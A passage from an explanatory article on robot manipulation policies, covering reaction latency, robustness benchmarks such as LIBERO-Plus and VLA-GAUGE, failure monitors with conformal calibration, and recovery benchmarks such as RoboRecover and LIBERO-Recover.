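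Lu and colleagues also trained π0.5 to play table tennis with a robot arm, using about 14 minutes of demonstrations. The stop-and-wait version failed to respond to incoming balls. FASTER scored highest on both graphics cards because the arm started moving early enough to turn the racket and build up speed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that FASTER's shortcut may make the actions slightly less accurate, but reacting in time matters more when the ball is already on its way.

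### Fast and slow parts

A robot can also use two controllers, a fast one to respond immediately and a slow one to work out what has happened. Smith and Gini (1986) called these the "reflexive" and "reflective" parts of an industrial robot's software in *Reliable Real-time Robot Operation Employing Intelligent Forward Recovery*. The reflexive part was a self-extending state machine like the one they later described for the IBM arm. When a sensor reading signalled a failure, the arm stopped while the reflective part examined a log of recent events and planned a repair.

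In the researchers' example, a block slips out of the gripper and a touch sensor detects the loss of contact. The reflective part applies the rule that dropped parts fall straight down, and sends the gripper to the spot below. In the sample log, the block slips at time 43 and the arm restarts at time 200, while a normal run finishes at 48. The times have no stated unit, but the pause is more than three times as long as an entire normal run. The delay does no harm if the block is lying on a table. The researchers had built only prototype and simulated components, and their recovery rules covered simple, single failures.

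Current designs use neural networks for both planning and movement. Google's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 pair a large planning model with a small one that generates movements, as Black and colleagues describe in their paper on training. Sendai and colleagues object that the small model still has to wait for the large one's output. If engineers let it continue without waiting, it may act on an outdated interpretation of the scene.

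Sendai and colleagues add a small network that corrects every action just before the robot carries it out. If the large model's chunk contains the action a_base for this moment, the robot carries out

a = a_base + Δa

where the small network computes Δa from the latest observation, the planned action and its position in the chunk. On 12 fast-moving simulated tasks with a delay of four steps, this raised the success rate to 86.5 per cent, compared with 62.9 for real-time chunking and 51.2 for plain switching. With no delay, all three methods reached about 90 per cent. The small network learned from the same demonstrations as the large one, so it can move the gripper after a cup that has slid sideways, but it has no source for a response that the demonstrations lack. Sendai and colleagues leave tests in unfamiliar situations to future work.

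Two-speed designs therefore do not solve the difficult problem of how the fast part can act sensibly before the slow part has identified the situation. Suppose the kitchen robot pulls at the cupboard and the door resists. The robot should pull harder if the hinge is stiff, but stop pulling if a child is leaning on the door. The fast part measures the same force in both cases, and the slow part may need a second to recognise the child.

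Engineers can give the fast part a provisional response, such as holding the current force without increasing it, much as people respond by reflex before they know what has happened. Holding the force is reasonable with either cause, but it would be wrong if the child's fingers were caught behind the handle. Letting go would free the fingers, but it would be a bad general rule for a robot that also carries full cups. The Cruise car had the same problem after its collision. Its preset response to a side impact made things worse, although its rule about wheel slip limited the harm without identifying the cause. Engineers have to choose a provisional response in advance, and it can work even when the cause is unknown, but only if it is safe under every explanation that is still plausible.

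### What faster hardware would change

A slow response can result from delay, limited computing power or limited search, and a better processor helps with each to a different degree.

A shortage of computing power is the easiest limit to remove with money. Moving π0.5 from the cheaper card to the faster one cut its calculation time from 303 to 80 milliseconds and its average reaction time from 470 to 130. For this model, buying the better card helped much more than FASTER did. Xie and colleagues got a similar benefit without new hardware by giving their own small VLA a more efficient image-processing network. A calculation then took 0.226 seconds instead of 0.523, and success with moving objects rose from 29 to 47 per cent. Some of that improvement may have come from the new network extracting better information from the images, rather than from its speed.

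Reaction time includes delays that a faster processor wouldn't shorten. On Black and colleagues' wheeled robots, the average delay was 139 milliseconds: 97 for the model, 21 for the network connection, 11 for resizing images and 10 for everything else. Because the robots ran a calculation only every 25 steps, an event could wait another 500 milliseconds for the next image. An infinitely fast model would therefore reduce the longest reaction time only from 639 to 542 milliseconds, unless engineers also shortened the interval between calculations. A faster processor would let them do that, but the robot would then have to combine chunks more often without spoiling its grip. New chips also wouldn't make an arm accelerate faster or shorten a queue like the one for Waymo's remote staff during the blackout.

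A robot can examine only some of the possible explanations and plans before it has to act. Smith and Gini described the analysis of jammed or dropped parts as "often mathematically intractable". If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans. In the time it takes to examine them all, a computer a thousand times faster could examine every nine-step plan, which is only three steps longer. Better ways of ruling out plans would usually help more. But no amount of search can supply an action that the planner lacks, and faster computation doesn't help a learned policy that has no suitable response.

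Developers may also use faster processors to run larger models. Black and colleagues expect the best VLAs to grow along with their training datasets, so a robot with a processor twice as fast may take just as long to react.

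## Tests under changed conditions

A video of one successful run is weak evidence that a policy will respond well when conditions change. Researchers therefore use robustness benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that vary a task's conditions in a controlled way and measure how much the robot's performance drops.

### From a base task to a score

A benchmark starts from a base task that the policy can usually complete. Suppose a simulated kitchen robot puts a cup in a cupboard in 90 of 100 runs. The tester moves the robot's camera slightly, changes nothing else, and counts 60 successes in another 100 runs. The success rate has fallen by 30 percentage points and is now 67 per cent (60/90) of what it was.

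The drop in percentage points and the share of the original success rate that remains can rank policies in opposite orders. A weak policy whose success rate falls from 30% to 15% loses only 15 points, but that is half of its original rate. A policy that starts near zero can lose only a few points, so a small drop is a good sign only if the original success rate is high.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built their tests on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. They tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Averaged over the ten models, the published results give these drops:

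- Camera: the camera that views the scene from outside moves or turns (62 points).
- Starting pose: the arm's joints begin at different angles (60 points).
- Sensor noise: the images contain blur or fog (40 points).
- Layout: there are extra objects on the table, or the target is in a new place (30 points).
- Light: its colour, direction or strength changes (30 points).
- Instruction: a language model rewrites it (25 points).
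- Background: the table or walls have a different texture (23 points).

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of them. These include OpenVLA, which is an openly available VLA, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with improved training.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Light | Instruction | Background |
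|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

A second camera on the arm's wrist evidently helps when the outside camera moves, because the wrist view stays the same. But the second camera can't be the whole explanation, because π0 also receives several images and still fell to 15.8 per cent, while π0-FAST, a version that encodes its actions differently, kept 66.4 per cent.

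The sensitivity to the starting pose is what the work on compounding error would predict if nearly all the demonstrations began from one pose.

The layout results combine two changes. For five of the models, adding objects to the table made little difference, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions, much as SmolVLA appeared to do in the tests with familiar objects in new areas.

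Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only 16 points. To test whether this reflected a good grasp of language, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. The success rate hardly changed on the tasks in which the arm picks up a particular grocery item, and it fell markedly only on the long tasks. When they then named a different target from the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero.

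In nearly all the recorded runs of this second test, the arm carried out the original task rather than reaching for the tomato sauce and missing it. OpenVLA-OFT had therefore tolerated the rewording because its actions hardly depended on the words. This explanation fits π0 less well. It lost 33 points when the wording changed, so the instruction must have influenced its actions somewhat.

In a real kitchen, several things may change at once. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither of two changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction as a covariance among successful runs, which simplifies to

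Δ = (s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / S²

Suppose the success rate is 90 per cent without changes and 60 per cent with either change alone. Each change cuts the success rate by a third, so if their effects were independent, the rate with both would be 40 per cent and Δ would be zero. If the measured rate is only 30 per cent, then Δ = (0.3 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 2.4² ≈ −0.016. The size of Δ has no simple meaning, but the minus sign means that the two changes together lower the success rate more than their separate effects predict.

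Tests of OpenVLA-OFT combined two changes at a time, drawn from six types, with 2,000 runs for each condition. The model consistently performed worse under the combined changes than its results under each change alone would predict. A developer who tests one change at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well a robot handles several at once.

### What the 2026 benchmarks add

A small drop in performance under a changed condition may mean that a policy isn't using the input that changed. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found this in *Colosseum V2*, which compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining, on 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. They trained both policies on 100 demonstrations per task, then tested them under 19 changed conditions, with 200 runs for each task and condition.

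Replacing the instruction with random words made almost no difference to ACT, which had probably learned to identify the task from the image. On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64 per cent of its success rate when the instruction was reworded, 72 per cent when it was missing, and 91 per cent when it consisted of random words. Its actions clearly depended on the instruction, but it handled unfamiliar phrasing badly.

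π0.5 coped better with visual changes, which cost it 8 points on average with one arm and 10 with two, against about 29 for ACT on both. But without any changes, ACT succeeded in 29 per cent of one-armed and 45 per cent of two-armed runs, and π0.5 in only 21 and 13 per cent. Morgan and colleagues left tasks with a base rate below 10 per cent out of the averages, which reduces the problem of comparing drops from different starting points but doesn't remove it.

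*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) went further with combined changes, testing 12 models on 270 new scenes without additional training. Even before any disturbance, the models averaged a 32.9 per cent success rate on scenes that followed the rules of the LIBERO training tasks, and 7.2 per cent on scenes with features those tasks lacked, such as new kinds of object or new combinations of steps. SimpleVLA-RL, which had a reported success rate of 99.1 per cent on LIBERO itself, scored 8.0 per cent overall.

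They then applied three combinations of changes to every scene. The first added noise to the motor commands and altered the arm's starting pose. The other two made four and eight changes, including shifted images and larger objects. A score of 100 would mean a model did as well as before.

| Model | Two changes | Four changes | Eight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43.0 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| X-VLA | 52.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
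| GR00T N1.5 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

These scores are close to a worst case, because Xiao and colleagues chose settings and combinations that badly damaged the performance of two reference models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, without reducing both to zero. An ordinary combination, such as a dim lamp and a new tablecloth, would probably lower performance much less.

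A success rate also does not show what happens in individual runs. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore matched every changed run with an unchanged one that had the same starting state and random numbers. They tested GR00T N1.5 on four long household tasks, such as washing lettuce, in 1,040 simulated runs. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 73.8 per cent of the unchanged runs.

Turning the outside camera by up to 2 degrees left the success rate the same, but 8 of 80 runs had a different outcome: four went from success to failure and four from failure to success. A policy's results can therefore depend on tiny details even when its average success rate doesn't change.

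Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees and slightly blurring the images each lowered the success rate by 19 points. With the slight blur, 36 per cent of the new failures came before the robot had completed the first step of the task, compared with 19 per cent with the turned camera. With the heaviest blur, the robot never succeeded, and all 59 new failures came before it had completed the first step. Knowing where the robot stopped making progress helps a developer decide where to look for the problem, although the mistake may have begun earlier.

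Wang and colleagues kept only 4 of 16 candidate tasks because GR00T N1.5 was too unreliable on the others even under unchanged conditions. Two other models succeeded only once and twice in 40 unchanged runs, so there was no point in testing their robustness.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models often score higher, but not always. On the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6 per cent of tests and the newer OpenVLA-OFT in 69.6 per cent. In VLA-GAUGE's undisturbed tests, π0.5 scored highest, at 57.0 per cent. X-VLA, DeepThinkVLA and SimpleVLA-RL all appeared later in 2025, but none scored above 34 per cent. Size didn't explain the ranking either, since all five models with at least seven billion parameters scored below 25 per cent. None of the four benchmarks tested Helix 2.5, so they don't show how much Figure's pretraining on human video would help.

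Scores from different benchmarks shouldn't be ranked together. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera by as much as 75 degrees around the scene, while RoboCasa-Shift turns it by at most 10. Xiao and colleagues tested released versions of their models, while Morgan and colleagues trained π0.5 on their own demonstrations. This may be one reason π0.5's success rate without disturbances was 57 per cent in one study and 21 per cent on one-armed tasks in the other. Fei and colleagues removed tests that all or most models passed, leaving 10,030 of 14,000, which makes differences between models easier to see but lowers the scores.

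### Foreseen changes

These benchmarks cover only the kinds of change that their designers thought of and programmed into a simulator. Most of these are easy to describe with a number, such as an angle or a brightness. Even so, a change such as a moved camera can still be an unanticipated situation for a particular policy.

Xiao and colleagues narrow the range further by accepting a disturbance only if the goal, the type of skill required and the conditions for success all stay the same. This excludes a locked door, because the robot would have to fetch a key or leave the cup on the counter. Such disturbances test how well a policy can keep using the same approach in altered surroundings, while recovery benchmarks test whether it can switch to another approach when the first stops working.

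The scores also don't predict how often a robot will fail in somebody's home, because that depends on how common each change is there. π0 has an average success rate of 56 per cent over the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. Based on its benchmark scores, it would succeed 87 per cent of the time in a kitchen where half the runs were normal and half differed only in lighting. If half the runs instead differed only in the arm's starting pose, as might happen after the robot put something down, π0 would succeed only 50 per cent of the time.

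Developers can also train a model on the kinds of change that a test includes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included six of their seven kinds of change. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The training data left out the seventh kind, a change in the arm's starting pose, and success there rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The team had made the new data by replaying old movements in altered scenes, so it's not surprising that the arm learned little about starting from other poses.

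Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar result with π0.5 and their combination of four changes. Training on the LIBERO-Plus data raised the model's score by 10.9 points, while training on 11,250 of their own runs, made with the same combination at various settings, raised it by 31.8. This supports their claim that a detailed diagnosis helps developers choose training data. But they tested the improved model only on new scenes with the same combination, so it might not have improved at all on a different combination.

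People do knock cameras, and a developer who knows this should still include moved cameras in the training data. But a high score after that training is evidence that the robot can handle moved cameras, and only weak evidence that it can handle anything the developer left out.

### Keeping the novelty secret

One alternative is to hide the kind of change from the developers until the test. DARPA did this in its SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019. Some teams designed novelties and others built the agents that would face them. An agent worked through ordinary tasks, mostly in games and simulations, until a novelty appeared without warning. Evaluators measured whether the agent detected it, how often it raised false alarms, and how well it performed afterwards.

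NovPhy applies this approach to physical reasoning in a game like Angry Birds, where the player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs. It combines eight novelties, such as reversed gravity or a slingshot on the opposite side of the screen, with five physical situations that involve forces, rolling, falling and sliding. An agent that has worked out the new gravity should do better in all five situations, while a lucky shot will help in only one. Some agents that played the normal game well did much worse once a novelty appeared.

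Hiding novelties from developers tests how robots handle unanticipated situations better than a published list of camera angles does, but this kind of test is harder to maintain. Once a novelty becomes public, developers can train on it, so the testers need to keep coming up with new ones. The test is also limited to novelties the testers can imagine.

### Simulation and real robots

A simulator lets researchers run thousands of tests and change exactly one thing at a time, but a real gripper slips and bends in ways the simulator may not reproduce. Morgan and colleagues checked their simulator by repeating five tasks on a real arm, with ACT as the policy. They tried each task 20 times under each of seven conditions, including one with nothing changed, for 700 attempts in all.

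The real success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the simulated ones (R² = 0.49). Chance explains part of the mismatch, because with 20 attempts a true success rate of 50 per cent can easily produce a result of 40 or 60. The simulator predicted relative losses better. When the team expressed each result as a share of the success rate under unchanged conditions, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average.

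This gives limited support for using the simulator to compare the effects of changes. The real tests altered colours, lighting and object size, and removed the instruction, but did not move the camera or randomise the objects' starting positions. The team that built the benchmark also ran the check, using a single policy.

Independent tests on real robots are less common. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0-FAST in their own laboratory. They hadn't built the model and didn't train it for their setting. It completed simple tasks roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the time, and sometimes the arm froze partway through. These trials reflect what a buyer would experience better than a LIBERO score does, but without matched runs they can't show which feature of the laboratory caused a failure.

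### Agibot's day in a shop

On 2 November 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Agibot put six of its wheeled humanoid robots to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and streamed the shift live. The robots served customers and cleaned up through two mealtime rushes, an evening peak and a night. According to Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), people also tested the robots by putting obstacles in their way and asking them to tell ordinary cola from sugar-free.

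NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* gives 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 item retrievals and deliveries, 277 shelf inspections and restocking jobs, and 147 coffees. Greetings, which need no grasping, made up 39 per cent of the total. Without them, the average was about seven tasks per robot per hour.

Two robots failed the company's performance review. The shelf robot didn't keep up with what customers were buying. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route, went out of the shop and didn't return. Full bins are common in shops, so the robot seems to have had no suitable response to an ordinary situation.

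The reporting is too thin to be sure what happened with the bin. HotNews.ro's *Șase roboți umanoizi din China au lucrat în ture* says that the bin was blocking the robot's path, while Asianet Newsable reports that the robot should have picked it up. Both accounts go back to the Chinese site ITHome, and HotNews.ro got its version through two other publications. The task counts also vary. Qubit reports 167 portions of food and NDTV reports 126 hot-food orders, but only the lower figure fits the total.

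Qubit considers the event mainly good advertising for Agibot, and notes that the company didn't disclose how many people prepared the robots. The published counts include successes but not attempts, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Nor did human staff work a comparison shift. They would probably have emptied the bin, but might have fallen behind on the shelves too.

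## Noticing an error and recovering from it

Robustness benchmarks usually change something before the robot starts and count successes at the end. They reveal little about what happens in between, such as whether a robot that misses the cup tries again or continues to the cupboard with an empty gripper.

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, looked for cases in which the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm, noticed an error and recovered from it. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then tested each policy 20 times per task, for 320 trials in all. In many failed trials, the policy acted as if an earlier step had worked when it had not, for example by moving an empty gripper to the destination. Yu and Qiu call this "state mismatch". They counted a recovery when the arm ran into a problem, fixed it without help and continued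 the task.

| Policy | Trials completed | Failed trials with state mismatch | Recoveries, out of opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 52 of 53 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 38 of 54 | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 24 of 39 | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 16 of 35 | 8 of 26 |

Even π0.5 recovered less than a third of the time, and the numbers are too small to show that it recovers better than Wall-X. It is also unclear what Yu and Qiu counted as an opportunity to recover. ACT had unstable grasps in 50 failed trials, but they counted only 31 opportunities for it.

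### Three signs of trouble

A monitor is a program that computes a score during a run. The score should rise when something goes wrong. Most monitors for learned policies base this score on one of three signs.

Santhanam and colleagues treated unfamiliar input as a sign of error, measuring how far each camera image was from stored images of normal runs. The main drawback they report is that the robot sometimes starts a recovery when it could have carried on. The method does not help with a locked door, which looks normal.

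A second sign is inconsistency between the policy's predictions. Suppose a policy predicts actions in chunks of 50 and computes a new chunk after carrying out 25. The second half of the old chunk and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so the monitor can measure how much they differ. A large difference may mean that the policy has no stable response to what the camera shows, but it can also mean that the policy has switched between two equally good paths around an obstacle. This check also misses errors that the policy repeats consistently, such as continuing to pull at a locked door.

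Lack of progress is the sign most likely to reveal the locked door. If the door usually opens within three seconds and hasn't moved after six, something is wrong, whatever the cause. However, the alarm comes late, and the monitor needs a way to judge progress, such as a sensor on the door or a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions about images.

The signs miss different failures, so combining them should help. In 2024, Christopher Agia and colleagues combined a monitor for inconsistent actions with a vision-language model that judged the robot's progress. The two methods together detected 18 per cent more failures than either did alone.

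### Conformal calibration

Engineers have to choose a threshold score above which the alarm sounds. Santhanam and colleagues labelled some images as normal and others as anomalous, then chose the threshold that separated the two groups best. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only normal runs and guarantees a limit on false alarms.

Suppose engineers record n successful cupboard runs and note the highest score in each. For an error level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

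k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 calibration scores and an error level of 10 per cent, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The monitor raises an alarm if the score in a new run exceeds this threshold.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new run is normal and of the same kind as the 99 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score only if it ranks between 91st and 100th, which has a probability of 10 per cent. Ties can only lower this probability. The scores can follow any distribution, but there must be enough calibration runs. Eight would be too few, because k would be 9 and there would be only eight scores.

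The 10 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate could easily be 7 or 13 per cent. Each calibration score is the highest in a whole run, because a threshold based on single images would allow false alarms on 10 per cent of images, and a run contains hundreds.

A low rate of false alarms doesn't mean the monitor detects failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would have the same guarantee, but it would raise an alarm in about 10 per cent of runs whether or not the robot failed.

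The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any of the calibration runs would not change the probabilities. If the engineers recorded all 99 runs in daylight and the robot now works by lamplight, every image may be a little further from the stored ones, and the alarm might sound in half of all normal runs. Engineers can calibrate on failures instead. With 99 failed runs and the 10th smallest score as the threshold, the monitor misses at most about 10 per cent of failures of the same kind. But usually neither set of runs represents an unanticipated situation, so the alarm may still sound, but the calculation no longer gives a probability that it will.

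### A detector that checks every step

In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to detect failures in images from simulated runs. Annotators marked the moment when each recorded run had clearly gone wrong, and the VLM learned to output 0 for images from before that moment and 1 for all later ones.

In 80 scenarios that it had not trained on, the version for two-armed robots correctly flagged 84.6 per cent of the later images and wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of the earlier ones. The researchers then used it to monitor two policies in 200 runs each, all of which began after something had gone wrong. It checked every step, and a single positive answer raised an alarm. It raised an alarm in 152 runs with one policy and 166 with the other.

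If the detector missed each image independently with a probability of about 15 per cent, it would almost never miss a whole run. Its errors therefore seem concentrated in particular runs, though in some of them the policy may have corrected the problem before the alarm sounded. The labels also count every image after the deviation as trouble, even if the robot later recovers, so the VLM may partly have learned to distinguish late images from early ones.

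### Asking for help

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind used conformal calibration to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability.

The calibration score for a task is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct step. The robot keeps every step with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is the threshold from the formula above. It acts if only one step is left, and otherwise asks. With q = 0.7, the cutoff is 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person meant. If the plastic bowl has 0.9, the robot goes ahead.

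At an error level of 10 per cent, the steps the method keeps include the correct one in at least 90 per cent of tasks like those used for calibration. Ren and colleagues reported that their method needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the alternatives they tested. The guarantee holds only if people answer correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It covers uncertainty about what to do, so it wouldn't help a robot that confidently chooses the right bowl and then drops it.

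### Stopping, asking or carrying on

Once an alarm sounds, the simplest fallback is to stop. This is usually right for an arm pulling at a door, because the door can be opened later. It may be wrong for an arm holding a pan of oil over a lit burner, because the oil keeps getting hotter. The robot should first take the pan off the heat, which it can do only if someone has prepared this response or the policy has learned it.

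A self-driving car on a motorway has the same problem. If it detects an unfamiliar object beside the road, carrying on might have a 1 per cent chance of causing a crash, and stopping in the lane a 5 per cent chance. Stopping would then be more dangerous than ignoring the alarm. Slowing down and leaving at the next exit may be safer than either.

A robot that asks a person for help still has to choose what to do until the answer arrives. Stopping to wait works well in a kitchen, but a car on a motorway needs a safe way to keep moving. Remote staff may also be slow or mistaken, as some of the robotaxi cases showed, and a person who takes over may not succeed. In a small test by Li and colleagues, a human operator took control of a simulated arm in 50 runs that had gone wrong and completed the task in 82 per cent of them.

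Carrying on is the right choice after a false alarm, and sometimes after a true one. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, point out that a failure signal alone doesn't establish that a repair would turn out better than continuing. Their system has no alarm. Each time the policy finishes the part of a chunk it is due to carry out, the system compares up to three options:

1. Carry out the policy's next actions.
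2. Move the camera to a better viewpoint and let the policy compute new actions from there.
3. Use a conventional planner to move the gripper to the object's current position and grasp it.

One network predicts the scene after each option, another scores how far the task would have progressed, and the robot chooses the option with the highest score. In five simulated tasks, the researchers either hid the object from the camera or made it slip. The policy alone succeeded in 13.3 per cent of runs, the best fixed repair strategy in 21.7 per cent and the full system in 30.0 per cent. Comparing the options evidently helped, but the robot still failed in most runs. The system also has to move the camera before every choice, even when it then carries on.

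### RoboRecover

A test that measures recovery separately from ordinary skill has to start after the mistake. RoboRecover contains 2,000 scenarios that start this way, half in the LIBERO simulator and half in RoboTwin, which simulates two-armed robots. Each scenario includes a recording of actions that led to an error, such as a lost grasp or a gripper at the wrong object. The simulator replays these actions, then hands control to the policy being tested, which receives the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. Li and colleagues reserved 200 scenarios in each simulator for testing.

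These are the LIBERO results for six policies:

| Policy | Success from the normal start | Success after a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM ranked first from a normal start but fourth after a deviation, while π0.5 rose from fourth to first. π0.5's 16-point lead in recovery is too large to attribute to chance. A developer who looked only at the normal-start results would have chosen the wrong policy for a kitchen where things often go wrong.

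But the second column doesn't predict how often the policies recover in ordinary use. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if four screening policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, which removed the easiest and hardest cases. Only 42 of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios came from mistakes that policies made on their own. In 127, the researchers added random disturbances to the motor commands, and in 31 a person created the problem.

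### Testing policies on their own failures

All 200 RoboTwin test scenarios came from failed runs of four of the six policies tested there. Annotators kept a moment from a run only if the policy did not recover afterwards. This affects the comparison between policies, because the policy that produced a scenario had already failed in it once and the others had not.

When they tried again, the four source policies recovered in 15 to 20 per cent of the scenarios that came from their own failures. For each group of scenarios, another policy recovered in 58 to 70 per cent. Some of this difference is real, since a policy that misjudged a situation once will probably misjudge it again. But choosing scenarios from a policy's own failures would make any policy look worse in this comparison.

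The four sources also contributed unequally. SmolVLA supplied 83 of the 200 scenarios and π0.5 supplied 56, while Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA supplied none. The other 61 came from X-VLA and LingBot-VLA, a different model from LingBot-VA. Averages for those 61, calculated from the published group results, give a different picture:

| Policy | Own failures in the test | Recovery, all 200 | Recovery, the 61 from other sources |
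|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 0 | 60% | 64% |
| Fast-WAM | 0 | 49% | 49% |
| SmolVLA | 83 | 33% | 52% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 33% | 49% |

Fast-WAM's 16-point lead over SmolVLA and π0.5 disappears. But the 61 scenarios aren't neutral either, because SmolVLA and π0.5 were among the policies used to screen them. If X-VLA failed all five screening attempts at a scenario, the scenario stayed in the test only if the other three screening policies succeeded at least twice. This favours SmolVLA and π0.5 over Fast-WAM, which wasn't used in the screening. A fair comparison would need scenarios that come from policies outside the test and are screened by a different group of policies.

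The problem is smaller on LIBERO, where only 5 of the 200 test scenarios came from UnifoLM's unaided failures and 12 from those of π0.5. It can't explain why UnifoLM's performance fell so far unless UnifoLM also produced many of the randomly disturbed runs. Li and colleagues do not report which models produced those runs.

### From retrying to clearing an obstruction

RoboRecover's overall scores combine simple repairs with difficult ones. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,178 failure scenarios into four levels by what the robot has to do to recover. The failures arose while six models attempted 130 simulated tasks. A vision-language model located each failure and proposed its level, and people checked samples of its answers.

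The last two columns summarise 24 published success rates per level, from six models on four groups of tasks.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Example | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retry the same action | The gripper missed, but the object hasn't moved | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | Adapt the action | A juice carton has fallen over and needs a different grasp | 22% | 42% |
| 3 | Restore the object first | A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, which the robot must put right | 14% | 35% |
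| 4 | Restore something else first | Another bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | 3% | 12% |

At level 4, half of the 24 results were zero, including all six models' results on the largest group of tasks. In the wine bottle example, a model reached straight for the bottle and pushed a bowl into a worse position. It should have moved the bowl first, although the instruction didn't mention it.

The results behind these averages contain two irregularities. On the largest group of tasks, three of the models did better at level 3 than at level 2. The published table also gives π0 and OpenVLA-OFT identical non-zero results in six places, which would be a surprising coincidence and may be a reporting error. Neither problem affects the main pattern, since no model exceeded 12.4 per cent at level 4 on any group of tasks.

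Policies may do badly after a failure because they have seen few failures in training. Liu and colleagues therefore had people demonstrate 3,184 recoveries by teleoperation and trained two models on these and the ordinary demonstrations. The average recovery rate rose from 17.8 to 21.2 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0 to 25.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. Success on the ordinary tasks hardly changed, from 86.5 to 87.2 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and from 97.1 to 96.6 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT.

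Liu and colleagues conclude that learning to act from a failed state doesn't teach a policy to recognise its own failures during a normal run. This is plausible, but OpenVLA-OFT could have improved by at most three points on the ordinary tasks. Training also made only one pass over about half of the combined data, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

Shorter action chunks also helped. Recovery rates fell on all four groups of tasks as the number of actions carried out between calculations rose from 4 to 32. At 20 actions a second, the robot went without new images for 0.2 seconds with the shortest chunks and 1.6 seconds with the longest. But earlier tests on a real arm showed that very short chunks can spoil a grasp, so the best length for recovery may not be the best for the rest of the task.

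### Going back and borrowing corrections

Retrying can make recovery harder, because each failed attempt may move the objects further from their positions in the demonstrations. In one run that Liu and colleagues examined, GR00T N1.5 failed while trying to stack two bowls. It could complete the task when restarted from states saved before the failure, but not from any state saved afterwards.

A robot might recover from an error by going back to an earlier state. On the LIBERO scenarios in RoboRecover, Li and colleagues restarted π0.5 from 30 steps before the marked deviation, and its success rate rose from 64.4 to 74.0 per cent. When they used their detector to time the return, the rate was 77.0 per cent. However, the simulator restored the whole scene, including any object that the robot had moved, whereas a real robot can only move its arm back. The result is therefore stronger evidence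 for intervening early than for a method that a household robot could use.

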